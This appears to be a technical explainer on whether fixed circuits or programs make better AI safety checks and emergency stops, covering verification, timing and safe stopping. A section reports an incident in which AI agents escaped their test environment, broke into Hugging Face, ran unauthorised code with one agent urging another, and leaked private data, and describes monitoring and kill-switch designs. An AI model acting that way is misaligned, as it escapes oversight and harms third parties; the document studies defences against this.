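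Melo and colleagues would restore the guarantee with a global step counter that forces the agent into a final state. A fixed circuit can do this easily, since a counter with 20 flip-flops could cut an agent off after about a million actions. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), the version of the paper in *Scientific Reports*, adds an alternative, a score U = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that rises with time until it exceeds any possible reward. This is much weaker than a counter, because it ends the run only if the agent actually maximises the score.

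The paper's claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable is also too strong. For example, a program could take a number and report whether twice that number is the sum of two primes. It would halt on every input, but determining whether it ever reports "no" for a number above 1 would again mean settling Goldbach's conjecture. For decidability, the input must also be limited in size. A step counter does this indirectly, because a program that stops after a million steps can read only a limited amount of input.

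### Why finite memory does not settle the matter

The halting problem concerns machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states. If it returns to an earlier state and receives no new input, it will repeat itself forever. A checker could therefore run any program until it either stopped or repeated a state.

Checking every state would take far too long for most programs. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle proves that no shortcut works in every case, because a checker that is right about all programs with m bits of state needs on the order of 2^m steps for some of them. It also needs roughly m bits of memory of its own. Melo and colleagues make a similar point informally and suggest designing systems so that a full check takes about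 2^80 steps. They call this tractable, but it would take 38 million years at a billion steps a second, and two weeks at a billion billion.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that Melo and colleagues' restriction helps only with one fixed, finite system at a time. No algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds for finite systems of every size, a result that goes back to Boris Trakhtenbrot in 1950. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide whether a safety property will survive an AI's next change to itself. A system can keep its certificate only if its behaviour has stopped changing.

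The owner of the packing arm needs a proof about only one check, not about all finite machines. A fixed circuit's behaviour doesn't change unless the circuit breaks or somebody tampers with it, so the proof about the twelve gates would still hold even if the AI rewrote itself. A program in permanent read-only memory has the same advantage, provided the processor runs nothing else.

### How programs get the same guarantee

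The easiest way to make a program finish is to limit its loops. A loop that adds up the last ten one-second torque totals makes ten passes whatever the numbers are. If a programmer uses only loops whose number of passes is fixed before they start, and never lets a function call itself, directly or through others, the program must finish. Some languages, such as Agda, accept only functions that their checker can prove will finish. These languages are not Turing-complete, but few safety checks need the programs they exclude.

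A program that is certain to end may still take too long. Three nested loops of a million passes each make 10^18 passes in total, which would take about 32 years at a billion passes per second.

Engineers therefore calculate an upper limit on the running time, a method called worst-case execution time analysis. They find the longest path through the program and add up the longest time each instruction on it can take. Suppose the firmware in the elbow executes 62 instructions, 12 plus five for each of the ten totals, and none takes more than ten clock cycles. The check then needs at most 620 cycles, which is just under eight microseconds on a processor that runs at 80 million cycles a second. A new torque reading arrives only every thousand microseconds. The calculation is much harder for a fast modern processor, which is one reason to run safety checks on slow, simple chips. On a fast processor,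 the same instruction may take a few cycles if the data is in nearby memory and hundreds if it is not.

Some systems enforce such limits on programs that strangers write. Linux lets users load small programs, written in a form called eBPF, into the core of the operating system, but only if a verifier can first prove them safe. Pérez-Acle gives this verifier as an example of a checker that avoids the impossibility result by rejecting some safe programs. The cryptocurrency network Ethereum instead gives every transaction a computation budget, called gas, and stops the transaction if the budget runs out.

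A proof can cover more than running time. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers proved that its code does what its specification requires. The kernel is the part of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Gerwin Klein and colleagues published the original proof in 2009. It covered about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly 20 person-years. A company could run the arm's AI and its safety check as separate programs on seL4 and rely on the kernel to keep the AI from overwriting the check. The proof assumes that the hardware works and that somebody has set the permissions correctly.

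A watchdog timer protects against errors in the analysis. It cannot make a stuck program finish, but it stops the arm if the program does not report in time. The program should report only after a complete check, since it could otherwise get stuck in a loop that keeps sending reports. With a running-time limit and a working watchdog, either the program finishes its check or the arm stops within a known time. This is nearly as strong as the guarantee that a combinational circuit always finishes, but it requires more analysis.

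### How far anyone can test a circuit

Complete testing is the most convincing way to establish that a circuit follows its rule, because it requires no trust in a proof or in the tool that produced it. At 100 million tests a second, though, the times soon get out of hand:

| Input bits | Combinations | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the torque circuit) | 1,024 | 10 microseconds |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 43 seconds |
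| 48 | 281 trillion | 33 days |
| 64 | 18 billion billion | about 5,800 years |

Memory bits also add to the number of combinations to test, because the circuit's response depends on what it has stored. The compact version of the ten-second average has about 200 bits of memory and the same ten inputs, so it has roughly 10^63 combinations. The tester would also have to bring the memory into each of its states.

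In 1994, Intel learned that its tests had missed a flaw in its Pentium processor. The chip gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions because one of its lookup tables lacked five entries. Dividing one 64-bit number by another involves 128 input bits, so no manufacturer could have tested every case. Software updates could not restore the missing entries because the circuit was fixed, and Intel set aside $475 million, largely to replace the processors.

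Chip designers now rely heavily on proof. One common method, equivalence checking, checks whether two descriptions of a circuit give the same output for every input. For the arm, an engineer might write "allow if t is at most 120, the guard is closed and the emergency stop is released", and a tool would turn this into gates. A second tool then feeds the same inputs to both versions, adds a gate that outputs 1 when their outputs differ, and searches for an input that produces a 1. If it proves that none exists, the two versions are equivalent. Like complete testing, equivalence checking cannot show that the engineer chose the wrong limit.

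In the worst case, this search is very hard. Equivalence checking is co-NP-complete: a counterexample can be confirmed quickly, but no known method can always show quickly that none exists. Equivalence checking is at least as hard as showing that a logical formula can never be true, because a formula can never be true exactly when its circuit is equivalent to one that always outputs 0.

In practice, solvers often succeed on circuits with many thousands of gates. When a solver hits a contradiction, it identifies the few choices that caused it and rules out that combination everywhere else, which can eliminate an enormous number of inputs at once. The two versions also usually have similar internal structure, so the tool can prove that small pieces near the inputs match, merge them, and work towards the output. Two 64-bit comparators that would take 5,800 years to test completely are easy for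 such a tool because the argument for one bit position carries over to the next. Multipliers are harder because two designs can compute the same product with very little internal structure in common. Tegmark and Omohundro say that solvers of this kind were in routine use on chip designs by 2000.

Even the worst case is somewhat easier than many researchers assumed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the logic problem Young used for ambiguous instructions, needs exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The proof was machine-checked, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Engineers can translate a circuit comparison into a 3-SAT problem whose size grows in proportion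 to the number of gates, so a faster worst-case method for 3-SAT also gives a faster one for equivalence checking. But a running time can grow more slowly than any exponential and still be far too long for a large circuit. Whether these problems can be solved in polynomial time is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

### When regulators count hardware as fully checked

Aviation and nuclear regulators have to decide when testing is enough. DO-254, the aviation standard for electronic hardware, classes devices as simple or complex. A device is simple if tests and analysis together can show that it works correctly, with no anomalous behaviour, in all foreseeable operating conditions. Any other device is complex, and its developer has to supply evidence of how the design was produced, including requirements that reviewers can trace through to the finished circuit. The torque circuit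 would almost certainly count as simple, but a large FPGA design would not, even if it contained no software. Similarly, under DO-178C, the aviation standard for software, testing every possible input can replace some other verification work if the program is simple and isolated and its inputs are limited.

Nuclear plants run several copies of a safety system side by side, but a design mistake shared by the copies could make them all fail together, which is called common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on digital safety systems, Branch Technical Position 7-19, accepts a backup of a different design as one way to address this risk. Editions from the 2010s also accept testability, which means the device is simple enough for engineers to test every combination of inputs and every sequence of internal states, and verify every output. The plant then doesn't have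 to assume that the device contains a hidden design mistake.

The torque circuit meets this standard even with a flip-flop for the reset rule, which only doubles the combinations to 2,048. The circuit that averages torque over ten seconds fails, although its logic is also fixed. A microcontroller that runs the torque rule as a program would fail too, because its memory and registers have far too many states, even though the rule reads only ten bits. Small circuits have this advantage over programs, but it disappears quickly as the circuit grows.

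### How far a proof reaches into the world

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proofs well beyond chips and kernels. They propose that powerful hardware should run only programs that carry a machine-checked proof of safety, and that drones and DNA synthesisers should require proofs too. They base this on the fact that proofs are hard to find but easy to check, and mention a complete proof checker written in 300 lines of Python. *Provably Safe AI*, a later talk, proposes "vericoding", in which a person writes the specification, an AI writes the program and the proof, and a small checker confirms the proof. People then have to trust the specification and the checker, but not the AI.

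They also argue that mathematical proof is the only reliable path, because if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. This is correct for a machine with a complete description, since trying every state would itself be a proof. But such a proof may have 2^m steps, so a machine can be safe even if its proof is too long to write down.

The larger disagreement is about the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design with a mathematical model of the AI's surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification within the model. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He also thinks even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is much too large for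 today's verification tools. He says that proving a DNA sequence is harmless to people would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, replies that the model has to be sound but not exact. A sound model's predictions are always true, though they may be loose. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. For the arm, an engineer might establish that the motor never delivers more than 5% above the commanded torque. Limiting the command to 80 newton-metres then guarantees at most 84, and the proof needs no theory of friction in the gearbox. If a sensor reads 90, the model was wrong, and the arm should switch to a simpler backup controller. The paper recommends this kind of monitoring.

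One critic in the comments under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful bounds of this kind are feasible, and added that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The second complaint seems unfair, because engineers have good reason to monitor the assumptions a guarantee rests on. The first is stronger, because bounds tend to loosen as calculations get longer. If x lies between 0 and 1, the simplest method of calculating with ranges puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Over the billions of operations in a neural network, this error can grow until the bound is too wide to rule anything out.

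For a single motor, the bound stays tight, and a technician can measure whether it holds. Nobody has a comparable model for whether a message will manipulate its reader. Even for the motor, the proof covers only torque, so the arm could crush a pinned packer without contradicting any theorem about the circuit.

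## How quickly each kind of check stops a machine

A correct decision protects a packer working near a robot arm only if the arm stops in time. A fixed circuit can decide within nanoseconds, but the decision is usually the shortest part of stopping a robot arm.

### Sensing, decision, cut-off and run-down

A stop has four parts. Sensing lasts from the start of the danger until a signal reaches the check, and the decision lasts from then until the check sends a stop command. During cut-off, the contactor opens and the brake engages. During run-down, the brake slows the arm to a standstill.

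The arm keeps moving at full speed until the brake engages. If v is its speed, t the total time for sensing, decision and cut-off, and a the rate at which the brake slows it, the stopping distance is

d = v × t + v²/(2a)

Suppose the arm moves at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, with 20 milliseconds for sensing and 20 for cut-off. Braking takes 0.3 seconds and 1.5²/(2 × 5) = 0.225 metres. Sensing and cut-off add 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.06 metres. The rest depends on the decision:

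| Check | Decision time | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed circuit | 5 nanoseconds | 0.285 m |
| Firmware in the elbow | about 1 millisecond | 0.287 m |
| Program on a separate computer | 10 milliseconds | 0.300 m |
| Stalled program with a watchdog | 100 milliseconds | 0.435 m |

The firmware runs in eight microseconds, but it reads the sensor only once a millisecond, so it may wait up to a millisecond for the next reading.

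Replacing the 10-millisecond program with the circuit shortens the arm's stopping distance by 1.5 centimetres. Slowing the arm by 3% would do the same, and a brake twice as strong would shorten the distance by 11 centimetres. So the critics are right about the arm, as long as its program runs on time.

The stopping distance grows much more if the program stalls. When this happens just as the signal arrives, the arm keeps going for 100 milliseconds until the watchdog trips, and it takes 15 centimetres more to stop than with the circuit. The formula assumes a constant speed until the brake engages. If the AI's faulty command makes the arm speed up at 5 metres per second squared during that time, the arm takes 0.35 metres to stop with the circuit, 0.39 with the working program and 0.74 with the stalled one.

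Stop categories, which distinguish cutting the motor's power at once from braking under power, affect the run-down but not the decision.

### Why a program's timing varies

The delay along a circuit's longest path depends on how fast its transistors can charge or drain the wires between gates. Designers calculate it for a slow chip, a high temperature and a low supply voltage. The delay doesn't depend on what programs the machine is running.

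A safety check written as a program usually shares its processor with other programs, so it may have to wait while the operating system's scheduler runs them. Devices such as the network card can also delay the check by sending interrupts, signals that make the processor pause its current work to handle them. Even while the check is running, it may have to wait for memory that another program is using.

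Giacomossi, Tomasic and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling Analysis of UAV Flight Control Workloads on PREEMPT_RT Linux*, measured such waits on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. Their test program calculated flight commands for a simulated drone 250 times a second, while other programs loaded the processor and memory as navigation and image recognition would. Under Linux's ordinary scheduling, with its priority raised, the program waited 0.14 milliseconds on average before it could start, and 9.4 milliseconds at most. The average wait would add 0.2 millimetres to the arm's movement, and the longest would add 14 millimetres.

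Most of that delay is avoidable. When Giacomossi and colleagues gave the program top real-time priority, the longest wait fell to 1.8 milliseconds. Also using PREEMPT_RT, a version of Linux that lets urgent programs interrupt most of the operating system, cut it to 0.22 milliseconds. With PREEMPT_RT but ordinary scheduling, waits could still reach 9.0 milliseconds.

*LITHE* (2026) describes a more drastic method, which keeps the scheduler off one processor core. The control program on that core loops until its next task is due instead of sleeping. It ran 1,000 times a second, and its start times varied by less than 3.11 microseconds. The variation grew when a compiler was running on another core, probably because the two programs competed for memory. Giacomossi and colleagues also attribute most of their remaining variation to competition for memory. That delay arises in the hardware, so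 it could also affect a hardware check that shared memory with the AI.

### Longest measured delay and guaranteed limit

The floor plan of the warehouse has to allow for the longest delay, however rare it is. To stop within 0.285 metres even when the program stalls, the arm would have to run at 1.13 metres per second, a quarter slower. It would move every carton at that lower speed, even though the program might stall only once a year.

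Measurements alone cannot establish the longest possible delay. *From Tracepoints to Timeliness* (2025) reports a worst delay of 51.58 microseconds on another small computer with real-time Linux, but a longer run might have produced a worse one. Each test by Giacomossi and colleagues covered 10,000 starts, which is only 40 seconds of flight. If delays are independent, a test with no wait above 0.22 milliseconds shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about three starts in 10,000 wait longer than that, which could still mean one every 13 seconds.

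The twelve gates and the elbow's firmware have calculated maximum delays of five nanoseconds and eight microseconds, respectively. Such limits are so hard to calculate for a busy Linux computer that designers mostly rely on measurements, and *LITHE* states that its method lacks the formal guarantees of a verified real-time system.

A guaranteed limit on response time is a better argument for hardware than average speed. But a small processor that runs only the check has nearly the same advantage. Giacomossi and colleagues put the typical variation in timing on such processors below 10 microseconds, and the arm moves 0.015 millimetres in that time.

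Predictable timing also allows a shorter watchdog timeout. With a 20-millisecond timeout, the arm would need only 0.315 metres to stop after the program stalls. But a program that normally takes 10 milliseconds and sometimes waits another 9.4 would take 19.4 in total, and a slightly longer wait would trip the watchdog even though the program was working properly. The designer has to make the program's timing more regular before shortening the timeout.

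### Short circuits in the motor drive

The electronics that drive the arm's motor need protection within microseconds. Power transistors in the drive switch the motor current on and off thousands of times a second. If two transistors that should alternate are on at the same time, they short-circuit the supply, and the current can destroy them almost immediately.

Makhdoom, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Circuit Performance Analysis of Commercial 1.7 kV SiC MOSFETs*, tested how long silicon-carbide power transistors survive a short circuit. They lengthened a short-circuit pulse one microsecond at a time until each transistor failed. The survival time was 32 microseconds at 400 volts, 12 at 600, 7 at 800 and 4 at 1,100. They tested only one transistor at each voltage with the standard control voltage, so another sample might give somewhat different figures. At 600 volts the current peaked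 at 54 amperes, so over 30 kilowatts were heating a single transistor.

The transistor at 800 volts failed about 11 microseconds after the pulse ended, so even a successful shut-off can come too late. Older silicon transistors have traditionally survived for around 10 microseconds, according to *Characteristics of a 1200 V Hybrid Power Switch*.

The elbow's firmware would be much too slow to protect the transistor. It reads its sensors once every millisecond, which is 250 times as long as the transistor survived at 1,100 volts. Even if the firmware started immediately, it would take eight microseconds to run, longer than the transistor survived at 800 or 1,100 volts. A circuit that compares the current with a limit can decide in well under a microsecond, which leaves most of the survival time for sensing the current and switching the transistor off.

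*Design of 400 V Miniature DC Solid State Circuit Breaker* describes a prototype with a fault-detection circuit of this kind. During its short-circuit test, a control signal also forced the transistor off after 3 microseconds in case the breaker malfunctioned, so that figure is a limit the designers set for the test rather than a measured response time.

A fixed circuit is well suited to short-circuit protection because the rule is as simple as a fuse's. The circuit protects the motor drive but does not shorten the 0.3 seconds the arm needs to brake.

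### An emergency stop with two processors

Real emergency-stop systems often rely on programs. *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System* (Wen and Tan, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, describes a prototype for autonomous vehicles in confined areas. Wen and Tan wrote it for a single chip that combines ordinary processors with an FPGA.

The system has two channels, each with its own contacts on the emergency-stop button. Channel A runs on a Cortex-R5, a processor designed for real-time work. Channel B runs on a MicroBlaze, a processor that is built from the FPGA's programmable gates but still executes a program. The two channels use different processors and programs so that a single mistake is less likely to disable both.

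Each program repeats its main loop every millisecond, so it reads a pressed button within about a millisecond if nothing delays the loop. It then needs extra time to filter out contact bounce, the brief flickering of a mechanical switch as it opens or closes. A fixed circuit would need a similar filter, which typically takes a few milliseconds, so it loses part of the advantage of responding in nanoseconds when the signal comes from a button.

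The channels exchange status messages every five milliseconds. If Channel A receives no valid message from Channel B for 30 milliseconds, it declares a fault. Each channel also has a watchdog that restarts it after 50 milliseconds without progress. The arm would move 4.5 centimetres in 30 milliseconds and 7.5 centimetres in 50. But either channel can order a stop alone, so a person who presses the button while one channel is stalled doesn't have to wait for the watchdog to restart it.

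These times are design settings, and Wen and Tan report no measured time between pressing the button and stopping a machine. The prototype's outputs only switch indicator lamps. The tests show that the channels react correctly to disconnected wires and artificial faults but do not cover a contactor, a brake or a moving vehicle.

The thesis also shows how ordinary code can delay a safety check. Channel B's program sends debugging messages over a serial cable, and its main loop waits for each message to finish sending. At a common serial speed of 115,200 bits per second, an 80-character message takes seven milliseconds, during which the program should have checked the button seven times. Wen and Tan recommend removing this output from the loop and adding a separate hardware watchdog, which would allow a timeout of 10 to 50 milliseconds.

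### A claim of nanosecond checks

Chenu Melchior, of Al Ain University, proposes hardware that would check an AI agent's action in under 5 nanoseconds and shut the agent down in under a microsecond. The abstract of the original document, on the research repository Zenodo, lists these figures as specifications and mentions no prototype or measurement. The proposed design includes a checker for limits on actions, counters for the agent's resource use, a communications filter, a kill switch, and a timer that requires regular proof that the system is still working.

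The 5 nanoseconds are one clock cycle at 200 megahertz, the speed given in the abstract. A simple comparison can finish in that time. The torque circuit would do so even with slow gates that take a nanosecond each.

However, the proposed system is also meant to support 16,384 agents at once. If they all submitted an action at the same moment to a single checker that handles one per cycle, the last would wait 82 microseconds. The designer could avoid this by using many copies of the checker, but that would require a larger chip.

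The communications filter is likely to take longer too. It would search messages for up to 10,000 forbidden patterns with a finite automaton, a circuit that moves from state to state as it reads the text. At one character per cycle, it would take 5 microseconds to check a 1,000-character message.

Shutting down a chip in under a microsecond by blocking its clock signal seems possible, but stopping a robot arm takes longer. Authenticating the shutdown order can also take time. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes a chip off-switch, tested as a circuit design, that needs about 1,376 clock cycles for this, or 7 microseconds at 200 megahertz. When regular proof-of-life signals stop arriving, Chenu Melchior's own timer waits between 100 milliseconds and 60 seconds before it acts, so the last microsecond is a tiny part of the delay.

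### Time to recognise the danger

The 20 milliseconds allowed for sensing in the arm example would be enough for a light curtain, which only has to detect a broken beam, but recognising a person in a camera image often takes longer.

Sudhakar (2026), in *Amygdalic Decision Architecture for Embedded AI Systems*, proposes combining image recognition with a hardware check. Small neural networks would classify what the camera sees, and an FPGA would use the result to look up one of several pre-wired actions. Sudhakar estimates that the neural networks would take about 10 milliseconds, sending the result less than 1, and the FPGA's lookup less than 0.1. Recognition would therefore take at least 100 times as long as the lookup. Nobody has built the system yet, and Sudhakar leaves worst-case timing analysis to future work.

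The design treats each picture separately, but Sudhakar suggests waiting for several consistent results before acting. This would reduce spurious trips but slow the response. With a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, three matching results can take 100 milliseconds, plus processing time. At 1.5 metres per second, the arm moves 15 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, the same distance it moves during the watchdog delay.

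People are slower still. If a supervisor needs one second to notice the danger and hit the emergency button, the arm travels another 1.5 metres or finishes its movement. Choosing between gates and a program then makes a difference of less than 1%. This applies to any emergency stop that only a person can trigger, including the "hardware lifeline" that the Princeton researchers first proposed.

### OpenAI's 30-minute procedure

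For an AI agent that works on computers, recognition can take minutes or days. The 30 minutes that Axios reported for OpenAI's responders begin only after an alert. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue that alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. An hour can therefore pass between the first sign and the pause even on schedule, although responders can act sooner.

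The first stage of monitoring is fast. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which read the agent's reasoning and actions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says that responders would pause the training run or evaluation. The activity continues while they investigate, but if they are unsure, the rule requires them to stop it.

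OpenAI introduced the procedure after an incident in July 2026. During tests of their hacking skills, several of its models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. An alert led the company to investigate on 19 July, eight days later. One internal team had seen agents gain forbidden internet access in late May, but the first security responders in July did not know how serious this was.

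OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, an hour's delay would still have left time to act. OpenAI made this estimate after the break-in, and it also used the investigation's findings to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour, so they may do less well on a new kind of attack.

In other cases, half an hour could be too long. During the incident, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent gave it the go-ahead and a six-minute deadline, a fifth of the responders' 30 minutes. An agent that acts every two seconds takes 900 actions in half an hour. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems. That would remove the wait for a person, but recognising the problem would still take time.

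Stopping an agent also does not undo its earlier actions. The arm comes to rest 0.3 seconds after its brake engages, but an email an agent has sent stays in the recipient's inbox. In the July incident, agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Pausing them afterwards would not have made the data private again or erased any copies others had downloaded. Agents had also run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and a program on someone else's server can keep running after the agent that started it has stopped.

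For such actions, whether the check comes before or after the action matters more than how fast it is. If an email has to wait for approval, a ten-minute check delays it but lets nothing harmful out in the meantime. If the check runs only after the agent sends an email, even a circuit that takes 5 nanoseconds is too late to stop the first harmful one.

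## Whether stopping at once is safe

A fast stop protects people only if the machine is safe once it has stopped. The packing arm usually is, because its base is bolted down and its brakes hold it still. A two-legged robot falls over when its motors lose power, and it can land on the person the check was meant to protect. For many machines, the safest way to stop takes time and calculation.

### Three ways to stop a machine

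IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for the company's robot arms. In a category 0 stop, the control system removes power from the motors immediately. In a category 1 stop, it removes power only after the motors have brought the machine to a standstill. In a category 2 stop, the motors keep their power after the machine has stopped, so they can hold it in position.

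Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, calls category 0 an uncontrolled stop, because nothing steers the machine while it slows. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm can leave its programmed path. If the arm is reaching round a post and its shoulder stops before its elbow, the gripper may swing into the post. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path. Universal Robots still uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related parts of the control system develop a fault, presumably because a faulty controller might steer the arm badly.

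The sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* accepts categories 0 and 1 for emergency shutdown, but not category 2, which leaves the motors powered.

Modern motor drives usually cut the power with a function called safe torque off. It blocks the signals that switch the drive's power transistors, so the motor receives no current that could turn it. Parts of the drive can remain live. Safe torque off also does not brake the motor, so a heavy saw blade may spin for some time afterwards. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of a machine's working area while it coasts to a standstill. Gravity can also move a joint that carries weight. A hanging load falls 2 millimetres if its brake takes 20 milliseconds to engage, and it keeps falling if it has no brake.

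### What happens when the power goes

A robot arm bolted to a bench is easy to stop safely. When it loses power, springs apply its brakes and hold it in place, even through a long outage. This is safe unless the arm has trapped somebody.

An arm holding a load also needs a gripper that keeps its grip without power. If the packing arm lifts cartons with suction cups, the vacuum fades when the pump stops. A 10-kilogram carton that falls 1.5 metres hits the floor, or a person below, at over 5 metres per second. Designers can prevent this with a gripper that a spring holds closed, or with a valve that seals in the vacuum. Neither needs software. A sealed vacuum still leaks, so someone has to take the carton down fairly soon.

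A walking robot can fall even if all its joints lock. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, say that engineers must generally assume a locked pose is unstable. The study, by a group at the engineering association IEEE, puts the average current humanoid at 163 centimetres tall and 66 kilograms. If such a robot toppled like a rigid pole from a lean of five degrees, it would hit the floor in about 1.2 seconds, with its head moving at about 7 metres per second. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that such a fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

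A car that loses power in the middle lane of a motorway rolls to a halt with traffic approaching from behind. Engineers therefore want a self-driving car with a fault to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as being parked on the hard shoulder. To get there, its software has to keep steering and monitoring the road.

However, the controlled manoeuvre can be the wrong choice. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side collision. The taxi then pulled towards the kerb and dragged her about six metres. A simple rule to remain stopped after a collision would have prevented the dragging.

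A quadcopter drone starts to fall as soon as its rotors lose power. From 50 metres, it hits the ground after about 3.2 seconds at roughly 110 kilometres an hour, ignoring air resistance. Hovering or landing on clear ground would usually be safer, but the drone can hover only until its battery runs out. If the drone carries a parachute, a fixed circuit can cut the motors and release the parachute without navigation. The best response also depends on what is below. If a drone over an empty field is flying out of control towards a crowd, bringing it down at once may be the safest option.

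A software agent that stops halfway through a database change can leave the data incorrect. Suppose it is moving £100 between two accounts and has subtracted the money from one but not yet added it to the other. If an operator kills the agent at that moment, £100 is missing. Databases can prevent this with transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. The database keeps a log of the changes, which it uses after an interruption to undo any unfinished transaction. An agent that makes both changes in one transaction is therefore safe to kill at any moment, at least for the accounts.

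That protection usually covers only changes inside the database. Suppose the agent is refunding 400 customers through a payment company and recording each refund in the shop's database. If an operator kills it just after the 150th payment, the shop may have no record of that refund, and a second agent might pay the customer again. A switch that blocks the agent's credentials, like the one MuleSoft sells, would also prevent the agent from correcting the record. Stopping may still be right if the agent is stealing money, but someone has to correct any resulting errors.

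### Robots that have to balance

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company handled this problem in Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. Up to its third generation, Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit could fall if communication with the controller failed. Cutting power when a signal disappears is good fail-safe design for the packing arm, but it created a new hazard for Digit.

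In March 2025, Agility Robotics announced a category 1 stop for its robot Digit and an onboard safety PLC, an industrial computer dedicated to safety functions. The PLC can intervene if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision, and Digit can come to a controlled stop if it loses communication. Because a PLC runs a program, the company made stopping safer by adding software. The company still kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

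Agility designed the Digit 5, which it unveiled in September 2026, to work near people without barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, and stops or sits down if needed to avoid a collision. The company describes the safety control behind this response as software-based. Sitting makes sense because a seated robot has less far to fall if it then loses power.

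ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is still drafting a safety standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, and had opened consultation on a committee draft by June 2026. The standard covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication in about mid-2028. DIN lists the same text as a planned European standard, *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

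ISO's public summary says these robots could become unstable without power, but it doesn't specify how they should stop. Novanta says the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. The final standard may therefore let manufacturers choose how their robots stop. The Information's *Robot Makers Wrestle With How to Safely Pull the Plug on Humanoids* reports that some roboticists are divided over how strict the standards should be.

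One difficulty is that most existing safety standards require a stop to introduce no new hazards. Prather and Keller point out that a moving humanoid robot may have to shift its body or make other movements before it can rest safely. Those movements prevent a fall, but the robot could hit someone while making them.

Under a Chinese standard for humanoid robots, a robot that loses its connection to the control system or meets an unfamiliar situation must default to a safe state, such as freezing in place or slowly lowering its arms (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). Freezing is reasonable for a robot that has both feet on the ground and motors that keep it balanced, but a robot that locks its joints in mid-step will probably fall.

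### Why a controlled stop needs calculation

A fixed circuit can perform some controlled stops. To stop a conveyor smoothly, it only has to reduce the speed command by a fixed amount every millisecond until the command reaches zero. This takes a few flip-flops to store the speed and some gates to subtract from it.

Keeping the packing arm on its path requires more of the controller, which must store the rest of the path, read the angle of every joint and calculate how hard each motor should push. The calculation has to include the weight of the arm and the carton, whose effect on each joint changes as the arm moves.

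For a walking robot, the controller may also have to choose where to put a foot. Prather and Keller mention the "instantaneous capture point" as one measure of balance that a standard could use. In a simple model, the robot is a single mass moving at a constant height, and the capture point is where it must place its foot to come to rest:

x_c = x + v × √(z/g)

Here x is the position of the robot's centre of mass, v its forward speed, z its height above the floor and g the acceleration due to gravity. If the robot walks at 1 metre per second with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up, the capture point is 30 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass. The robot can stop without another step if a foot already covers that point, but otherwise it has to step there.

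A fixed circuit could evaluate this formula easily, but good inputs are harder to obtain. Robots typically estimate v by combining readings from the joints, motion sensors and feet. A camera system also has to check whether a pallet or somebody's foot is in the landing spot. Prather and Keller add that the usual safety ratings, which count dangerous failures per hour, are poorly suited to balance, because a robot can fall even when no part has failed.

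Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for a physical emergency brake to stop a robot when its AI fails. That is good advice for the packing arm. A walking robot would also need a balance controller that keeps working after the AI fails. That controller can be separate from the AI, but it will almost certainly run a program.

### Cutting the power after a deadline

When software carries out the controlled stop, a fixed circuit can limit how long it takes. When the check trips, the software starts braking and a hardware counter starts running. If the machine hasn't stopped when the counter reaches its limit, the circuit cuts the power. The software must not be able to reset the counter, since a faulty program could otherwise postpone the cut forever.

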